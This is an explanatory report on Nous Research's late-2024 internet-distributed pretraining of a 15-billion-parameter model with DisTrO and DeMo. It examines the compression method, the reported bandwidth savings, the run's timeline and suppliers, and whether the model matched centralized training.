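# Nous Research's December 2024 pretraining of a 15-billion-parameter model over the internet

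## How can a large model be trained over ordinary internet connections?

In late 2024 Nous Research, a small AI company known for its Hermes language models, pretrained a language model of about 15 billion parameters. VentureBeat's *Nous Research is training an AI model* reported during the run that Nous was showing its progress live on a public website. The GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic in modern AI, were in data centers in the United States and Europe and exchanged their results over the internet. Developers normally pretrain models at a single site, where fast dedicated cables connect the GPUs. Nous relied on DisTrO (Distributed Training Over-the-Internet), its own family of methods for reducing the data that GPUs have to exchange.

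Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model. The model is a huge formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. It receives text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from those before it. A number called the loss measures how wrong the predictions were. From the loss, the software computes a gradient, a list with one entry per parameter that shows which way to change that parameter to reduce the loss. An optimizer, usually AdamW for language models, then uses the gradient to update the parameters. Like most optimizers, AdamW keeps a running average of past gradients, called momentum, so that one unusual batch of text does not change the model too much. This whole process is one step, and a pretraining run repeats it thousands of times.

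A single GPU would take far too long to train a large model, so developers split the training text among many. In data parallelism, each worker (a GPU, or a group of GPUs acting as one) holds a complete copy of the model and computes a gradient from its own share of the text. To keep the copies identical, the workers average their gradients at every step and all apply the result. This averaging is called an all-reduce. According to *Elastic Gossip* (2018), the name comes from the "reduce" operation of functional programming and the fact that all workers get the result.

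The savings that Nous later claimed depend on how the all-reduce is carried out. In the naive method, every worker sends its whole gradient to every other worker. With p workers and a gradient of M bytes, each worker sends (p − 1) × M bytes per step, according to *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026). In a ring, each worker passes pieces of the gradient to its neighbor, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum along. Each worker then sends about 2(p − 1)/p × M bytes, which stays below 2M however many workers take part.

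For a 15-billion-parameter model like the one Nous trained, the gradient is 30 GB at 2 bytes per parameter. A connection of 100 megabits per second, a good home download speed, takes 40 minutes to transfer that once. Over a run of 24,000 steps, the transfers alone would take about 1.8 years, with the GPUs mostly idle. This is a low estimate for home connections, because a ring moves nearly twice as much data and home upload speeds are often far lower than download speeds. Data centers have faster connections, so the figure doesn't estimate what Nous's partners would have faced. It shows how much a method has to reduce transfer time to make training practical over what most people would call ordinary internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) does the same calculation for a 671-billion-parameter model at an upload speed of 60 megabits per second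 and gets 5,000 years.

There are two ways out: communicate less often, or send less each time.

*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, describes a method in which workers communicate less often. Each worker copies the shared model, trains alone for H "inner" steps with AdamW, and then subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The workers average these differences, and an "outer" optimizer applies the average to the shared model as if it were a gradient before the next round begins. With eight workers and H = 500, on models of up to 400 million parameters, the method required 500 times less communication than ordinary data parallelism and produced a model that was as good. In the 15-billion-parameter example, 24,000 steps would need 48 exchanges of 40 minutes, or 32 hours in all.

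The drawback is that the copies diverge while they train alone. The longer they do so, the less the average of their changes resembles the update that closely synchronized workers would have made. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) starts from this problem. The divergence did little harm in the original experiments, where going from 50 to 1,000 inner steps raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error that rises with the loss) by 2.9%. But the effect gets worse with more workers, and Epoch AI equates going from one node to eight with a 1.5-fold loss of training compute. Each exchange also still has to include a number for every parameter in the model.

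Peng, Quesnelle and Kingma (2024), in *DeMo*, object to this family of methods mainly on practical grounds. Taking more inner steps slows learning, while taking fewer requires more frequent communication. The best compromise depends on the number of nodes, the bandwidth, the architecture and the batch size, so users have to find it again for each new setting. In their own method, nodes still communicate at every step but send less data.

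### DeMo, step by step

DeMo stands for Decoupled Momentum Optimization. Two of its three authors work at Nous, and the third, Diederik Kingma, co-invented Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based. In DeMo, each worker keeps its own momentum and shares only the strongest part of it. At every step, each worker does the following.

1. It computes a gradient g from its own text and adds it to its own momentum m, after shrinking the old momentum a little: m ← βm + g. In the main experiments β was 0.999. There is no all-reduce, so the momentum of each worker goes its own way.
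2. It cuts the momentum into chunks, for example squares of 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers, and applies a discrete cosine transform to each. The transform rewrites the chunk as a sum of fixed wave patterns, from flat to rapidly alternating. Each coefficient gives the strength of one pattern. Nothing is lost at this point, since the inverse transform brings back the chunk exactly.
3. In each chunk it picks the k coefficients that are largest in absolute size and notes their positions.
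4. It applies the inverse transform to those k coefficients alone. The result, q, is the part of the momentum that it is about to share, and it subtracts this part from what it keeps: m ← m − q.
5. All workers send each other their coefficients and positions, an operation called all-gather. Where several workers picked the same position, the method averages their values. The inverse transform of the combined list gives Q, which is the same for everyone.
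6. Each worker updates its parameters x with the learning rate η: x ← x − ηQ. For language models the authors used x ← x − η sign(Q), so that every parameter moves up or down by the same amount.

JPEG image files use the same transform, and Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* uses that comparison to explain the method. A photograph changes gradually from pixel to pixel, so a few slow waves capture most of it. But while JPEG always favors the slow waves, DeMo takes the largest coefficients, whether their waves are slow or fast. If it also favored the slow waves, it would drop the same coefficients from every chunk at every step, which would systematically bias the model.

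For example, if a four-number chunk of momentum is [4, 3, 2, 1], its transform is about [5, 2.23, 0, 0.16]. The 5 is the coefficient of the flat pattern, and it accounts for 25 of the chunk's 30 units of "energy" (the sum of the squares). With k = 1, the worker sends only the 5 and its position. The other workers use it to rebuild [2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5], which has the right overall level but lacks the slope. The first worker subtracts these values from its own momentum, leaving [1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5], which retains the slope.

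If the next gradient is zero for this chunk and we ignore the slight shrinking by β, the remaining momentum transforms to [0, 2.23, 0, 0.16]. The largest coefficient is now 2.23, so the worker sends that. The other workers rebuild about [1.46, 0.60, −0.60, −1.46], and over the two steps they have received [3.96, 3.10, 1.90, 1.04], which is nearly the original chunk. Without the subtraction, the 5 would still have been the largest coefficient at the second step. The worker would have sent it again, the model would have been updated twice for the same gradient information, and the slope would never have been sent. The subtraction therefore prevents double counting and lets weak but persistent signals accumulate until they are large enough to send. Other compression methods use a similar technique called error feedback, but they keep what they haven't sent in a separate store. DeMo keeps it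 in the momentum itself, which saves memory.

The researchers said they did not know why a few coefficients should be enough in a real model. They based the design on three conjectures, chiefly that the fast-moving part of the momentum is concentrated in a few components, and that the slow-moving part can be applied later but must not be discarded. "A large leap of faith was needed," they wrote. A later version of the paper adds a convergence theorem, but whenever k is smaller than the chunk, the theorem's error bound contains a term that more training steps alone do not remove.

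The role of the cosine transform is also less clear than the comparison with JPEG suggests. In the later version, Peng and colleagues compared it with no transform and with a random one. It beat no transform and did about as well as the random one, while requiring less computation. Templar Research's *CCLoco* found the transform quite helpful when the selection ran over a whole block of parameters, but less so when the block was cut into chunks. Much of the benefit may come from the chunking and the leftover momentum.

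### From DeMo to DisTrO, and the savings

*A Preliminary Report on DisTrO* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024) announced results in August 2024 without explaining the method. The DeMo paper followed around the start of December, together with the 15B run. The DisTrO repository's front page, as copied by Ecosyste.ms on December 2, lists DeMo as the "original seed research/idea for DisTrO", and Nous later used the phrase "seed algorithm" in *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana*. DeMo is therefore the best available guide to how DisTrO works, though not a full description. For example, the August test used a variant called DisTrO-AdamW, while DeMo builds on a simpler optimizer.

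Reported savings vary enormously. The table compares Nous's figures with an outside measurement from *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025).

| Source | Setting | Reduction in data | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, DisTrO report | Pretraining, 1.2B model, 32 GPUs | 857 times | Measured |
| Peng and colleagues, DisTrO report | Pretraining, 1.2B model | Up to 1,000 to 3,000 times | "Preliminary tests" |
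| Peng and colleagues, DisTrO report | Post-training and fine-tuning only | Up to 10,000 times | Stated without data |
| Peng and colleagues, DeMo paper | Pretraining, 1B model, k = 32 | About 22 times | Measured |
| Peng and colleagues, DeMo paper | Pretraining, 1B model, k = 1 | About 700 times | Measured |
| VentureBeat, December 2024 | Pretraining | Up to 10,000 times | Nous's claim, as reported |
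| Nous Research, Psyche announcement | Every step of a run | 1,000 to 10,000 times | Stated without data |
| Sarfi and colleagues | DeMo, pretraining, 512M model | About 25 or 102 times | Measured |

In August, the figure of 10,000 applied only to fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining and adapts a model to particular uses. By December it was applied to pretraining, though no measurement appeared to support the change. The largest ratio in the DeMo paper's results is about 2,800, for a 300M model at a setting where the loss ended clearly above AdamW's. The August report is also inconsistent, because its summary gives a reduction of "four to five orders of magnitude", while a factor of 857 is slightly under three orders of magnitude.

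The measured 857-fold reduction in communication depends on an unusual baseline. The report puts the data each GPU receives per step at 74.4 GB for ordinary training and 86.8 MB for DisTrO. The 1.2-billion-parameter model has a gradient of only 2.4 GB, but the baseline is a naive all-reduce, in which each of 32 GPUs receives a full gradient from each of the other 31 (31 × 2.4 GB = 74.4 GB). The report counts DisTrO's traffic the same way, as 31 × 2.8 MB. The ratio is therefore a fair measure of how much smaller one worker's message became, but few people who care about bandwidth would use the naive method. A ring all-reduce would move about 4.65 GB per GPU, which is about 54 times as much as DisTrO.

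The DeMo paper avoids this problem by comparing one outgoing message with one gradient. At k = 32, the message is 110.32 MB and the gradient is 2,416.6 MB, a 22-fold reduction. The method sends only 32 of every 4,096 coefficients, or one in 128, but the reduction is smaller than 128-fold because each coefficient sent works out to about 12 bytes, position included, while an entry of the ordinary gradient takes 2. Sarfi and colleagues sent the same share of coefficients at about 2.5 bytes each and got a 102-fold reduction. Their figure of 25 is for four times as many coefficients. Any reported saving therefore depends partly on how the coefficients are encoded, and much of the gap between 22 and 857 comes from the choice of k and chunk size. The August test's 2.8 MB per message is close to the 3.44 MB that DeMo needs at k = 1, where its loss was slightly above AdamW's.

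For the 15B example, sending 22 times less data would cut the transfer time from 1.8 years to about a month, and sending 857 times less would cut it to about 19 hours, assuming the ratios hold for a model more than ten times as large. In August, Nous did not know whether they would, but guessed that they might improve. With k and the chunk size fixed, DeMo's message grows in proportion to the model, so the ratios could improve only if DeMo sent a smaller share of the coefficients.

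Sending fewer bytes does not always make training faster. *FlexDeMo* (From, Nielsen and colleagues, 2025) timed its own variant of DeMo on two machines connected at 100 megabits per second. A step took 0.96 seconds with k = 1 and 21.29 seconds with k = 32, compared with 11.35 seconds for AdamW with full gradients.

Sarfi and colleagues combined the two approaches in SparseLoCo, where workers train alone for 15 steps and then send only the largest entries of their accumulated change, at 2 bits each. Multiplying the paper's message sizes by the number of exchanges gives the total one worker sends over a full run of the 512M model: about 2,500 GB for ordinary data parallelism, 84 GB for DiLoCo, 24 GB for DeMo at its sparser setting, and under 1 GB for SparseLoCo at the same sparsity.

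### Downloads, and what Nous left unpublished

DeMo reduces downloads less than uploads. In a ring all-reduce, workers add their gradients together as they pass them on, so the sum stays the same size as a single gradient. DeMo's workers each pick different positions, so every worker has to collect every other worker's list, and the incoming data grows in proportion to the number of workers. From and colleagues pointed this out early, and the later version of the DeMo paper acknowledges it: with eight workers at k = 32, each one sends 128 times fewer numbers than usual but receives only 16 times fewer. Setting the two formulas equal shows that the advantage over a ring disappears once the number of workers reaches twice the compression ratio. That is about 1,700 workers at a ratio of 857, but only 44 at a ratio of 22, fewer than the 64 GPUs on which Nous ran the DeMo experiments.

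Downloads over a home connection would have slowed even the August test. By the report's estimate, the 86.8 MB needed for each step would take 6.9 seconds to download at 100 megabits per second. The test averaged about 2.9 seconds per step, so waiting for data would have more than tripled its length.

The DeMo paper presents its method as one for a small number of distant data centers, each of which uses ordinary data parallelism internally and acts as one large worker towards the rest. In a variant by From and colleagues, the GPUs of one machine also split the model itself among them, which also removes the original DeMo's requirement that the whole model fit on every GPU.

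Nous appears not to have published the exact DisTrO settings for the 15B run, such as k, the chunk size and the bytes per step. On the day Nous announced the run, its repository still marked the DisTrO paper and code as "Coming Soon". SourcePulse's *DisTrO by NousResearch*, an automated summary made when the repository was already a year old, still listed both as pending. Nous did release the code of Psyche, the software that coordinated the training, and it mentions "adaptive transmission rates" in the 15B run. That suggests the amount of data sent changed during training, but Nous does not explain how.

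In 2025, Nous described two refinements of DeMo in Psyche. Workers can start the next step while results from the last one are still arriving, which avoids much of the waiting. They can also send only the sign of each coefficient, using one bit instead of a full number, which Nous says makes the messages more than three times smaller. Nous does not say that the 15B run used either refinement, and operators must turn on the second for each run.

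## What happened during the run, and who supplied the hardware?

Nous Research grew out of a group of AI enthusiasts on the chat platform Discord, as co-founder Jeffrey Quesnelle recounted in an interview, *Jeffrey Quesnelle on Nous Research, large language models, and the human mind* (2025). After he posted a trick online that let Meta's Llama model handle longer texts, Bowen Peng wrote to him about a more advanced version, and another researcher invited him to a private server of about 30 people, which later became Nous's own. The company became known for Hermes, a series of chat models. The Nous Research release list includes versions of Hermes based on Llama, Mistral, Mixtral and Yi, which other developers had pretrained and given away. Nous did the fine-tuning, which is much cheaper than pretraining.

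Quesnelle worried about this dependence on a "benevolent third party", because giving away base models seemed to him almost economically unsound. "What if we don't get Llama 4?" he asked on a podcast from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (Peng, Quesnelle and Midha 2024, *DisTrO and the Quest for Community-Trained AI Models*). Nous could not build such a model because it did not have 20,000 H100s, the Nvidia GPUs that many AI companies were then using for training. But it had a large community of supporters, and he thought they would lend their GPUs if there were a way to train over the internet. When the programmer Simon Willison (2024) read the DisTrO report in August, he similarly imagined projects like SETI@home, which used volunteers' home computers to search radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life.

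### The timeline

Nous made the run public on 2 December 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms's copy of the DisTrO front page. VentureBeat reported the same day that training was already more than 75% complete, with about 57 hours left.

Those two figures give a rough length for the run. If the remaining 57 hours were less than a quarter of the run, the whole run took more than 4 × 57 = 228 hours, or nine and a half days, at a steady pace. VentureBeat's screenshot dates from the early afternoon of 2 December, so training should have ended late on 4 December or early on the 5th, and started on 25 November or before.

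The run may well have started several days before. A user called emozilla uploaded checkpoints (saved copies of the model), labeled from "step 500" to "step 24000", to a folder on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *15b-100bt*. The folder has no readme explaining what it is, but emozilla is Quesnelle. His Hugging Face profile links him to both Nous and the account that owns the folder, and he gave an emozilla address in the August DisTrO report. A 22 November copy of the folder owner's account page, Hugging Face's *bug-free-chainsaw*, already shows the folder as updated one day earlier.

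If training was under way by 21 November, the run lasted about two weeks, and 57 hours would have been about 18% of it, which fits VentureBeat's "more than 75%". Nous later said that it added machines during the run and that training then sped up. An early start fits that too, because the first three quarters would have taken longer than a steady pace implies. The 21 November upload could still have been a trial. The same account had updated a 1-billion-parameter model two days before, perhaps as a rehearsal.

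If the run ended near step 24,000, an average step took between 34 and 49 seconds, compared with about 2.9 seconds in the August test of a much smaller model. Longer steps leave more time to transfer data, so slow connections are less of a problem. At 100 megabits per second, a machine can download about 430 MB in 34 seconds. That is five times what each GPU received per step in August, though the larger model may have needed more data per step.

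### What the public saw

Visitors to distro.nousresearch.com could follow the model's scores on standard tests during training and see a simple map of the sites. VentureBeat's article, which includes one screenshot, is the best available description of the page. No archived copy of the live version seems to have surfaced.

Nous announced the run when at least three quarters of it was over, so it already knew that training had not collapsed. This made the live broadcast less useful as evidence, since the usual advantage over a later report is that the developer can't quietly drop a run that fails. The public watched the last few days in real time but had to rely on Nous for the record of the earlier part. The checkpoints on Hugging Face support that record somewhat, since their upload dates are from before the announcement.

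### The five suppliers

Nous Research named five sources of computing power, all of them professional providers:

- Oracle is a large business software company that also rents out computing from its data centers.
- Lambda Labs rents GPUs to AI developers. It was already a partner of Nous: in November 2024 Willison noted that it was hosting Nous's models, and he used its service to run the largest version of Hermes 3.
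- Northern Data Group is a German-listed company with data centers in Europe and the United States. Bussell and Ridsdale, in *Northern Data Group*, describe it as a cryptocurrency miner that was turning into a provider of high-performance computing. They wrote for Edison Investment Research, which had the company as a client.
- Crusoe Cloud is the cloud service of Crusoe, an American company. Crusoe (2025) advertises it as "purpose-built for the most demanding AI workloads".
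- The Andromeda Cluster began in 2023 as a pool of GPUs that the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross set up for startups.

Nous does not appear to have disclosed how many GPUs the run used, which supplier ran which site on the map, or how long each took part. None of the five suppliers seems to have published its own account of what it provided. It is also unclear whether they donated the computing time, discounted it or charged full price. VentureBeat wrote of "contributions", which could mean any of these.

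A rough estimate suggests that Nous used dozens of GPUs rather than thousands. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations (FLOP) per parameter per token. The name of the Hugging Face folder suggests 100 billion tokens, so a model with 15 billion parameters would need about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP. An H100 working at 40% of its peak speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so one would need about 6,250 hours. Finishing in nine and a half days would take about 27 H100s, or about 55 at half that efficiency. A longer run would need fewer. These figures are averages and assume that all the GPUs were H100s.

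That is a small number for suppliers of this size. Northern Data alone had over 18,000 H100s after one acquisition, according to Edison Investment Research's *Northern Data Group*. Any one of the larger suppliers could probably have hosted the whole run in a single building. So Nous spread the training across two continents to test whether the method would work, not because it couldn't find enough GPUs in one place.

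It is also unclear how varied the hardware was. VentureBeat called it "heterogeneous", but the only GPU it mentioned was the H100, which Nous had also used in August. The suppliers may have provided several types of GPU, or similar GPUs in different machines with different internet connections. This matters because workers that exchange results at every step have to wait for the slowest one, unless the software gives it less to do. A run that mixed H100s with consumer graphics cards would therefore be a harder test than one that used H100s in several cities. In January 2025, Nous said its Psyche software would support such a mix, but it did not say that the 15B run had used one.

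### What Nous said the run had shown

In the same January announcement, Nous reported that training had run for "11,000+ steps". It said training became faster and remained stable after it added machines from data centers midway. It also said that failures of individual machines had "zero impact" and that the software saved bandwidth by adapting how much it transmitted.

Nous's figure of 11,000 steps is strangely low, since the checkpoints go up to step 24,000. At a steady pace, the run would have passed step 11,000 in the last days of November, before the public had heard of it. Nous may have taken the figure from notes made during the run. Its wording, that the run "scaled from initial training" to that point, could also mean that the run kept adding machines until then. Nous has not explained the difference.

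Nous later explained that the Psyche software divides training into blocks of, for example, 500 steps, and pauses between blocks so that new machines can download the latest checkpoint and join. The first checkpoint of the 15B model is labeled step 500, so this run probably worked in a similar way. Anyone could partly check the claim that extra machines made training faster by calculating steps per hour from the full history of upload times on Hugging Face. This would show whether training sped up but not why, because the history doesn't record which machines were taking part.

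The claim about failures is plausible because every worker has the whole model, so no part of it is lost when one crashes. In Psyche, as Nous described it in 2025, the other machines report an unresponsive worker to a coordinator, which removes it from the run. The remaining machines later train on its share of the text.

But if the 15B run worked like DeMo, "zero impact" can hardly be literally true, because a crash would destroy whatever momentum the worker had not yet sent. The harm would probably be small, since the other workers train on similar text and should pick up much of the same signal. To measure it, an outsider would need to know when machines failed and what happened to the loss at those steps. Nous did not say how many failures there were, so it's hard to know how severe this test was.

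The claim about adaptive transmission is the hardest to check because checkpoints contain the model's parameters but no information about network traffic, and Nous does not appear to have published traffic logs.

### In what sense was the run decentralized?

The hardware was in different places and belonged to different owners. This is "decentralized training" in the narrow sense, and it is the part of the problem that DisTrO was meant to solve.

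Nous kept central control of the run. It chose the suppliers and ran the training with its own software, and its co-founder's account uploaded the checkpoints. Nous planned for Psyche to coordinate later runs through a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls, but had not launched that part as of January 2025. An ordinary server, presumably one of Nous's own, must therefore have coordinated the 15B run. Import AI (2024), a newsletter about AI research, described DeMo as a way to piece together "a big virtual datacenter" from distant computers. That description fits the 15B run well, although the virtual data center had a single operator.

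Participation was not open either. The community that Quesnelle had talked about in September did not supply the GPUs. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) criticize globally distributed training in general for this, writing that existing models "have only been trained with whitelisted participants". They were presenting a 72-billion-parameter model from a run that anyone could join, so they had an interest in drawing the contrast. But Nous's own plans support the point, since it intended to screen providers for the first phase of the Psyche network and open the network to everyone only later.

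Volunteers would have made the task much harder. Home connections are slow, and a stranger can send useless results to collect a reward or harmful ones to sabotage the model, so the other participants need a way to check the work. Nous Research wrote in 2025 that a practical method for this was "still an open problem". One difficulty is that two machines can process the same text correctly and still get slightly different results, so a small manipulation is hard to tell from normal variation. Nous could largely trust the five known companies it worked with.

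Having several hardware owners may still have made some practical difference. If Nous is right about how well the run coped with failures, a supplier could have withdrawn its machines without ending the training, as long as the others had enough GPUs to continue. But Nous could have stopped the run at any time.

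## Did the run match centralized training, and how good was the model?

When Nous announced the run, it said training showed "a loss curve and convergence rate that meets or exceeds centralized training", as quoted by Import AI. The convergence rate is how fast the loss falls. This is a much stronger claim than saying the software kept working for two weeks. If it is true, the model learned at least as much from each step as it would have in a single building.

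To test the claim, a developer would train the model twice, from the same starting parameters, on the same text in the same order and for the same number of steps. One run would use DisTrO over the internet, and the other would use AdamW with a full all-reduce at one site. The developer would then compare the two models' losses on text that neither had seen. AdamW would need a well-chosen learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step, because a badly tuned AdamW run is easy to beat.

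Nous Research does not appear to have published a comparison with centralized training for the 15B model. When it listed the run's achievements in January 2025, it gave no loss, test scores or centralized counterpart. Nous must have compared the loss curve with something, perhaps an unpublished centralized 15B run, its own smaller experiments or other developers' published curves. Other developers' curves would be a poor guide, since loss depends on the training text and how the software splits it into tokens.

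Nous also made the claim before the run was over. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which brings a final drop in the loss, so two loss curves that match three quarters of the way through may still end at different values.

The missing run would not have been very expensive. At two to three dollars an hour, a typical rental price at the time, the 6,250 H100-hours estimated above would have cost about $12,000 to $19,000, plus the cost of tuning. Nous later made this kind of comparison with Hermes 4.3, which it trained once centrally with AdamW and once over the internet with DisTrO, according to *Introducing Hermes 4.3*. But that was post-training, which starts from a finished base model, so the comparison is only weak evidence about pretraining at 15B.

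### The smaller comparisons

What Nous did publish is two sets of experiments on models less than a tenth of the size.

For the August 2024 DisTrO report, Peng and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model twice on 32 H100s. Each run took 25,000 steps and covered 105 billion tokens from Dolma, an open text dataset. The researchers used AdamW in the first run. In the second, they replaced it with DisTrO-AdamW and switched off every all-reduce, keeping the other settings the same. DisTrO, the compressed method, did better, with a final loss of 2.373 (a perplexity of about 10.7) compared with 2.449 (about 11.6) for AdamW.

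In similar experiments for the DeMo paper, Peng and colleagues trained models of about 300 million and 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, using 64 H100s. They compared AdamW with DeMo at several values of k, the number of coefficients that a worker sends per chunk. In the larger model, DeMo reached a lower training loss than AdamW even at k = 2.

The table shows scores, in percent, on the benchmarks that both sets of experiments used. HellaSwag involves choosing the most plausible continuation of a short passage, ARC-easy consists of school science questions, and PIQA tests everyday physical common sense. Guessing gives about 25% on the first two and 50% on PIQA.

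| Test | AdamW, 1.2B (August) | DisTrO, 1.2B (August) | AdamW, 1B (DeMo paper) | DeMo, 1B, k = 32 | DeMo, 1B, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 43.3 | 47.3 | 43 | 48 | 41 |
| ARC-easy | 47.6 | 46.2 | 51 | 55 | 52 |
| PIQA | 69.5 | 71.7 | 68 | 70 | 69 |

In the August report, DisTrO also scored higher on the three other tests. HellaSwag has about 10,000 questions, so chance variation from the choice of questions accounts for only about half a point, and gaps of four or five points are real differences between the models. The methods may not be the cause, because two runs of the same method with different random numbers also produce slightly different models, and neither publication reports repeated runs.

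These results are suspiciously good. DisTrO and DeMo discard or delay most of the information in the gradients, so at best one would expect them to do slightly worse than AdamW. They may be better optimizers in some respects, but a simpler explanation is that AdamW performed worse than it could have.

Using the same learning rate for different optimizers does not guarantee a fair comparison, because the same rate can produce steps of different sizes. In the version of DeMo used for language models, every parameter moves by the full learning rate at every step. AdamW scales each movement by how consistent recent gradients have been, so its steps are usually well below the full rate. If the chosen rate was too low for AdamW, a method that takes larger steps at the same setting would look better for that reason alone. Nous did not publish how DisTrO-AdamW computes its steps, so this is only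 a possibility for the August test.

Peng and colleagues compared their August AdamW baseline with a checkpoint of TinyLlama, a similar model from another group, trained on the same number of tokens. The baseline scored higher on three of the six tests and lower on the other three. That rules out a badly broken baseline, but it isn't a strong result, because the baseline should have had an advantage. It had completed its learning-rate schedule, while the TinyLlama checkpoint came from the middle of a longer run, before the final lowering of the learning rate.

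"Convergence rate" can be measured per training step or per hour. In August, DisTrO matched AdamW per step, but its run took about 16% longer on the same number of GPUs with fast connections (19.8 hours versus 17.1). On slow connections, DisTrO would be faster.

### Against a tuned AdamW

For the main experiments in the DeMo paper, Peng and colleagues took the AdamW learning rates recommended for OLMo, the open model family whose code they used. They said that searching for better rates over full-length runs would have been too expensive. They did adjust one other AdamW setting in short trial runs.

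A later version of the paper adds a fairer comparison with AdamW. The researchers trained the 300M model on 20 tokens per parameter, or roughly 6 billion tokens, which made each run small enough to repeat many times. They searched eight learning rates for AdamW and five values of a second setting. They wrote that DeMo "underperforms AdamW at equal update counts" after this tuning, but did not quantify the gap. Muon, a newer optimizer that also exchanges full gradients, did better than AdamW. DeMo still beat DiLoCo at similar levels of compression.

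This is the best available evidence on whether the method makes training worse, and it suggests that it does. It also suggests that DeMo's wins in the longer experiments were over an AdamW baseline that was good but not fully tuned. The paper's conclusion still describes DeMo as a replacement for AdamW with "no noticeable slowdown in convergence".

The 300M result may not apply directly to the 15B run, for two reasons. The tuned runs were short, and DeMo might catch up over 100 billion tokens. Model size may also matter. In the August report, Peng and colleagues wrote that 1.2 billion parameters seemed to be the smallest size at which DisTrO worked consistently, and that smaller models did not converge as well. If that trend continues at larger sizes, the penalty should be smaller for a 15B model than for a 300M one, but only a matched run at a larger size could confirm this.

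The 15B run plausibly came close to centralized training. From the smaller experiments, it's reasonable to guess that it matched centralized training, although nobody has shown this. There is much less evidence that it did better, because DisTrO and DeMo came out ahead only in cases where AdamW had not been fully tuned.

### The missing scores

The main outside judgment of the 15B model comes from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Later in December 2024, he wrote in his newsletter, Import AI, that the model's scores were "good and comparable" to those of equivalent models trained in one place. He gave no numbers and did not name the other models. He referred readers to an earlier issue for details. That issue quotes Nous's claim and links to the live website, but the only scores in it are for a different model, INTELLECT-1.

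Clark may have got the scores from the website, where VentureBeat had also seen test results during the run. VentureBeat's text gave no numbers either, so it is unclear what he was comparing. "Equivalent" is also vague. Few developers stop training a model of this size as early as Nous seems to have done, so there were few true equivalents. Being comparable to one of them would not make a model good by 2024 standards.

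### Are the Hugging Face checkpoints from this run?

The model is probably available, and if so, the missing scores could still be measured. The 15b-100bt folder on Hugging Face, to which Quesnelle's account uploaded checkpoints during these weeks, contains 29.1 GB of parameters, or about 14.5 billion at the usual 2 bytes each. A February 2025 copy of the page dates the last upload, "step 24000", to two months earlier, which fits a run that ended in early December.

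Quesnelle also seems to have prepared the starting model. Around 17 November 2024, a few days before the first observed update to the folder, he created *llama2-15b-gqa-init* under the name emozilla. Its name suggests an untrained 15B model in the Llama 2 design, and "gqa" probably stands for grouped-query attention, a variant that needs fewer parameters. The run more likely started from this model than from another of his, *llama2-15b-init*, which at 31.1 GB is too large to match the checkpoints.

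The number of steps is also consistent with the "100bt" in the folder's name. In August, Nous used batches of 2,048 passages with 2,048 tokens each, or 4.19 million tokens per step. At that batch size, 24,000 steps would cover 100.7 billion tokens.

However, none of this shows that DisTrO produced these checkpoints. They could also come from a centralized run that Nous made for comparison, and the "11,000+ steps" in Nous's January announcement give this some support. If the live run used batches twice as large as in August, 100 billion tokens would take about 11,900 steps. Nous's figure would then describe the whole run, and the 24,000-step checkpoints would have to come from another one. The obvious reason to train a second 15B model on the same amount of text would be to get the missing centralized baseline.

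The checkpoints more likely come from the live run. Nothing Nous published points to doubled batches, and running a baseline at the same time would have required twice the computing power. The first label, "step 500", also fits Psyche's 500-step blocks. If so, the 11,000 steps were a count from partway through the run.

The model's configuration file could not show whether the checkpoints came from the live run or a centralized one, because such files describe a model's design, not the optimizer that trained it. The upload times are more promising. They should show the speed-up that Nous described if the checkpoints came from the live run, whereas a centralized run on a fixed set of GPUs would have advanced at an even pace. The published Psyche code might also help if its batch settings for the run or its way of labeling checkpoints can be matched to the folder.

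The folder's history lists 42 changes. If the older versions are still available, anyone with a few GPUs could run the standard tests on them and plot how the model improved. That would show how good the model was, but not whether centralized training would have made it better.

### How good could it have been?

Training on only 100 billion tokens, just under 7 per parameter, limited how good the model could be, whichever optimizer was used. Under a common rule, named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, training on about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given amount of computation. By that rule, a 15B model needs 300 billion tokens, and the computation that Nous probably used, about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, would have given a lower loss with a model of about 8.7 billion parameters trained on 173 billion tokens. Many developers use far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller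 model trained for longer costs less to run.

The natural comparison is INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the startup Prime Intellect trained over the internet with a version of DiLoCo. Training finished on 22 November 2024, just before Nous announced its own run. It took 42 days on up to 112 H100s and covered 1 trillion tokens, according to *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024). The table compares INTELLECT-1 with the 15B model and with two centrally trained models from the same report. The FLOP figures use the rule of thumb above. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions on which guessing gives 25%.

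| Model | Training | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | FLOP | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nous 15B (inferred) | Decentralized | 100 billion | 7 | 0.9 × 10²² | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Pythia-12B | Centralized | 300 billion | 25 | 2.2 × 10²² | 68.8 | 26.5 |
| INTELLECT-1 | Decentralized | 1 trillion | 100 | 6 × 10²² | 72.3 | 37.5 |
| LLaMA-13B | Centralized | 1 trillion | 77 | 7.8 × 10²² | 81.1 | 46.9 |

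Pythia-12B, the closest match in size, was trained on three times as many tokens as the Nous model, with more than twice the computation, but still did hardly better than guessing on MMLU. Unless Nous had much better training text, its model probably did no better. On HellaSwag, the Nous model should have beaten the 47.3 of the 1.2B DisTrO model, which was trained on about as many tokens, and probably stayed below Pythia's 68.8. This range is rough, partly because the 1.2B model was given no worked examples before each question and Pythia was given ten.

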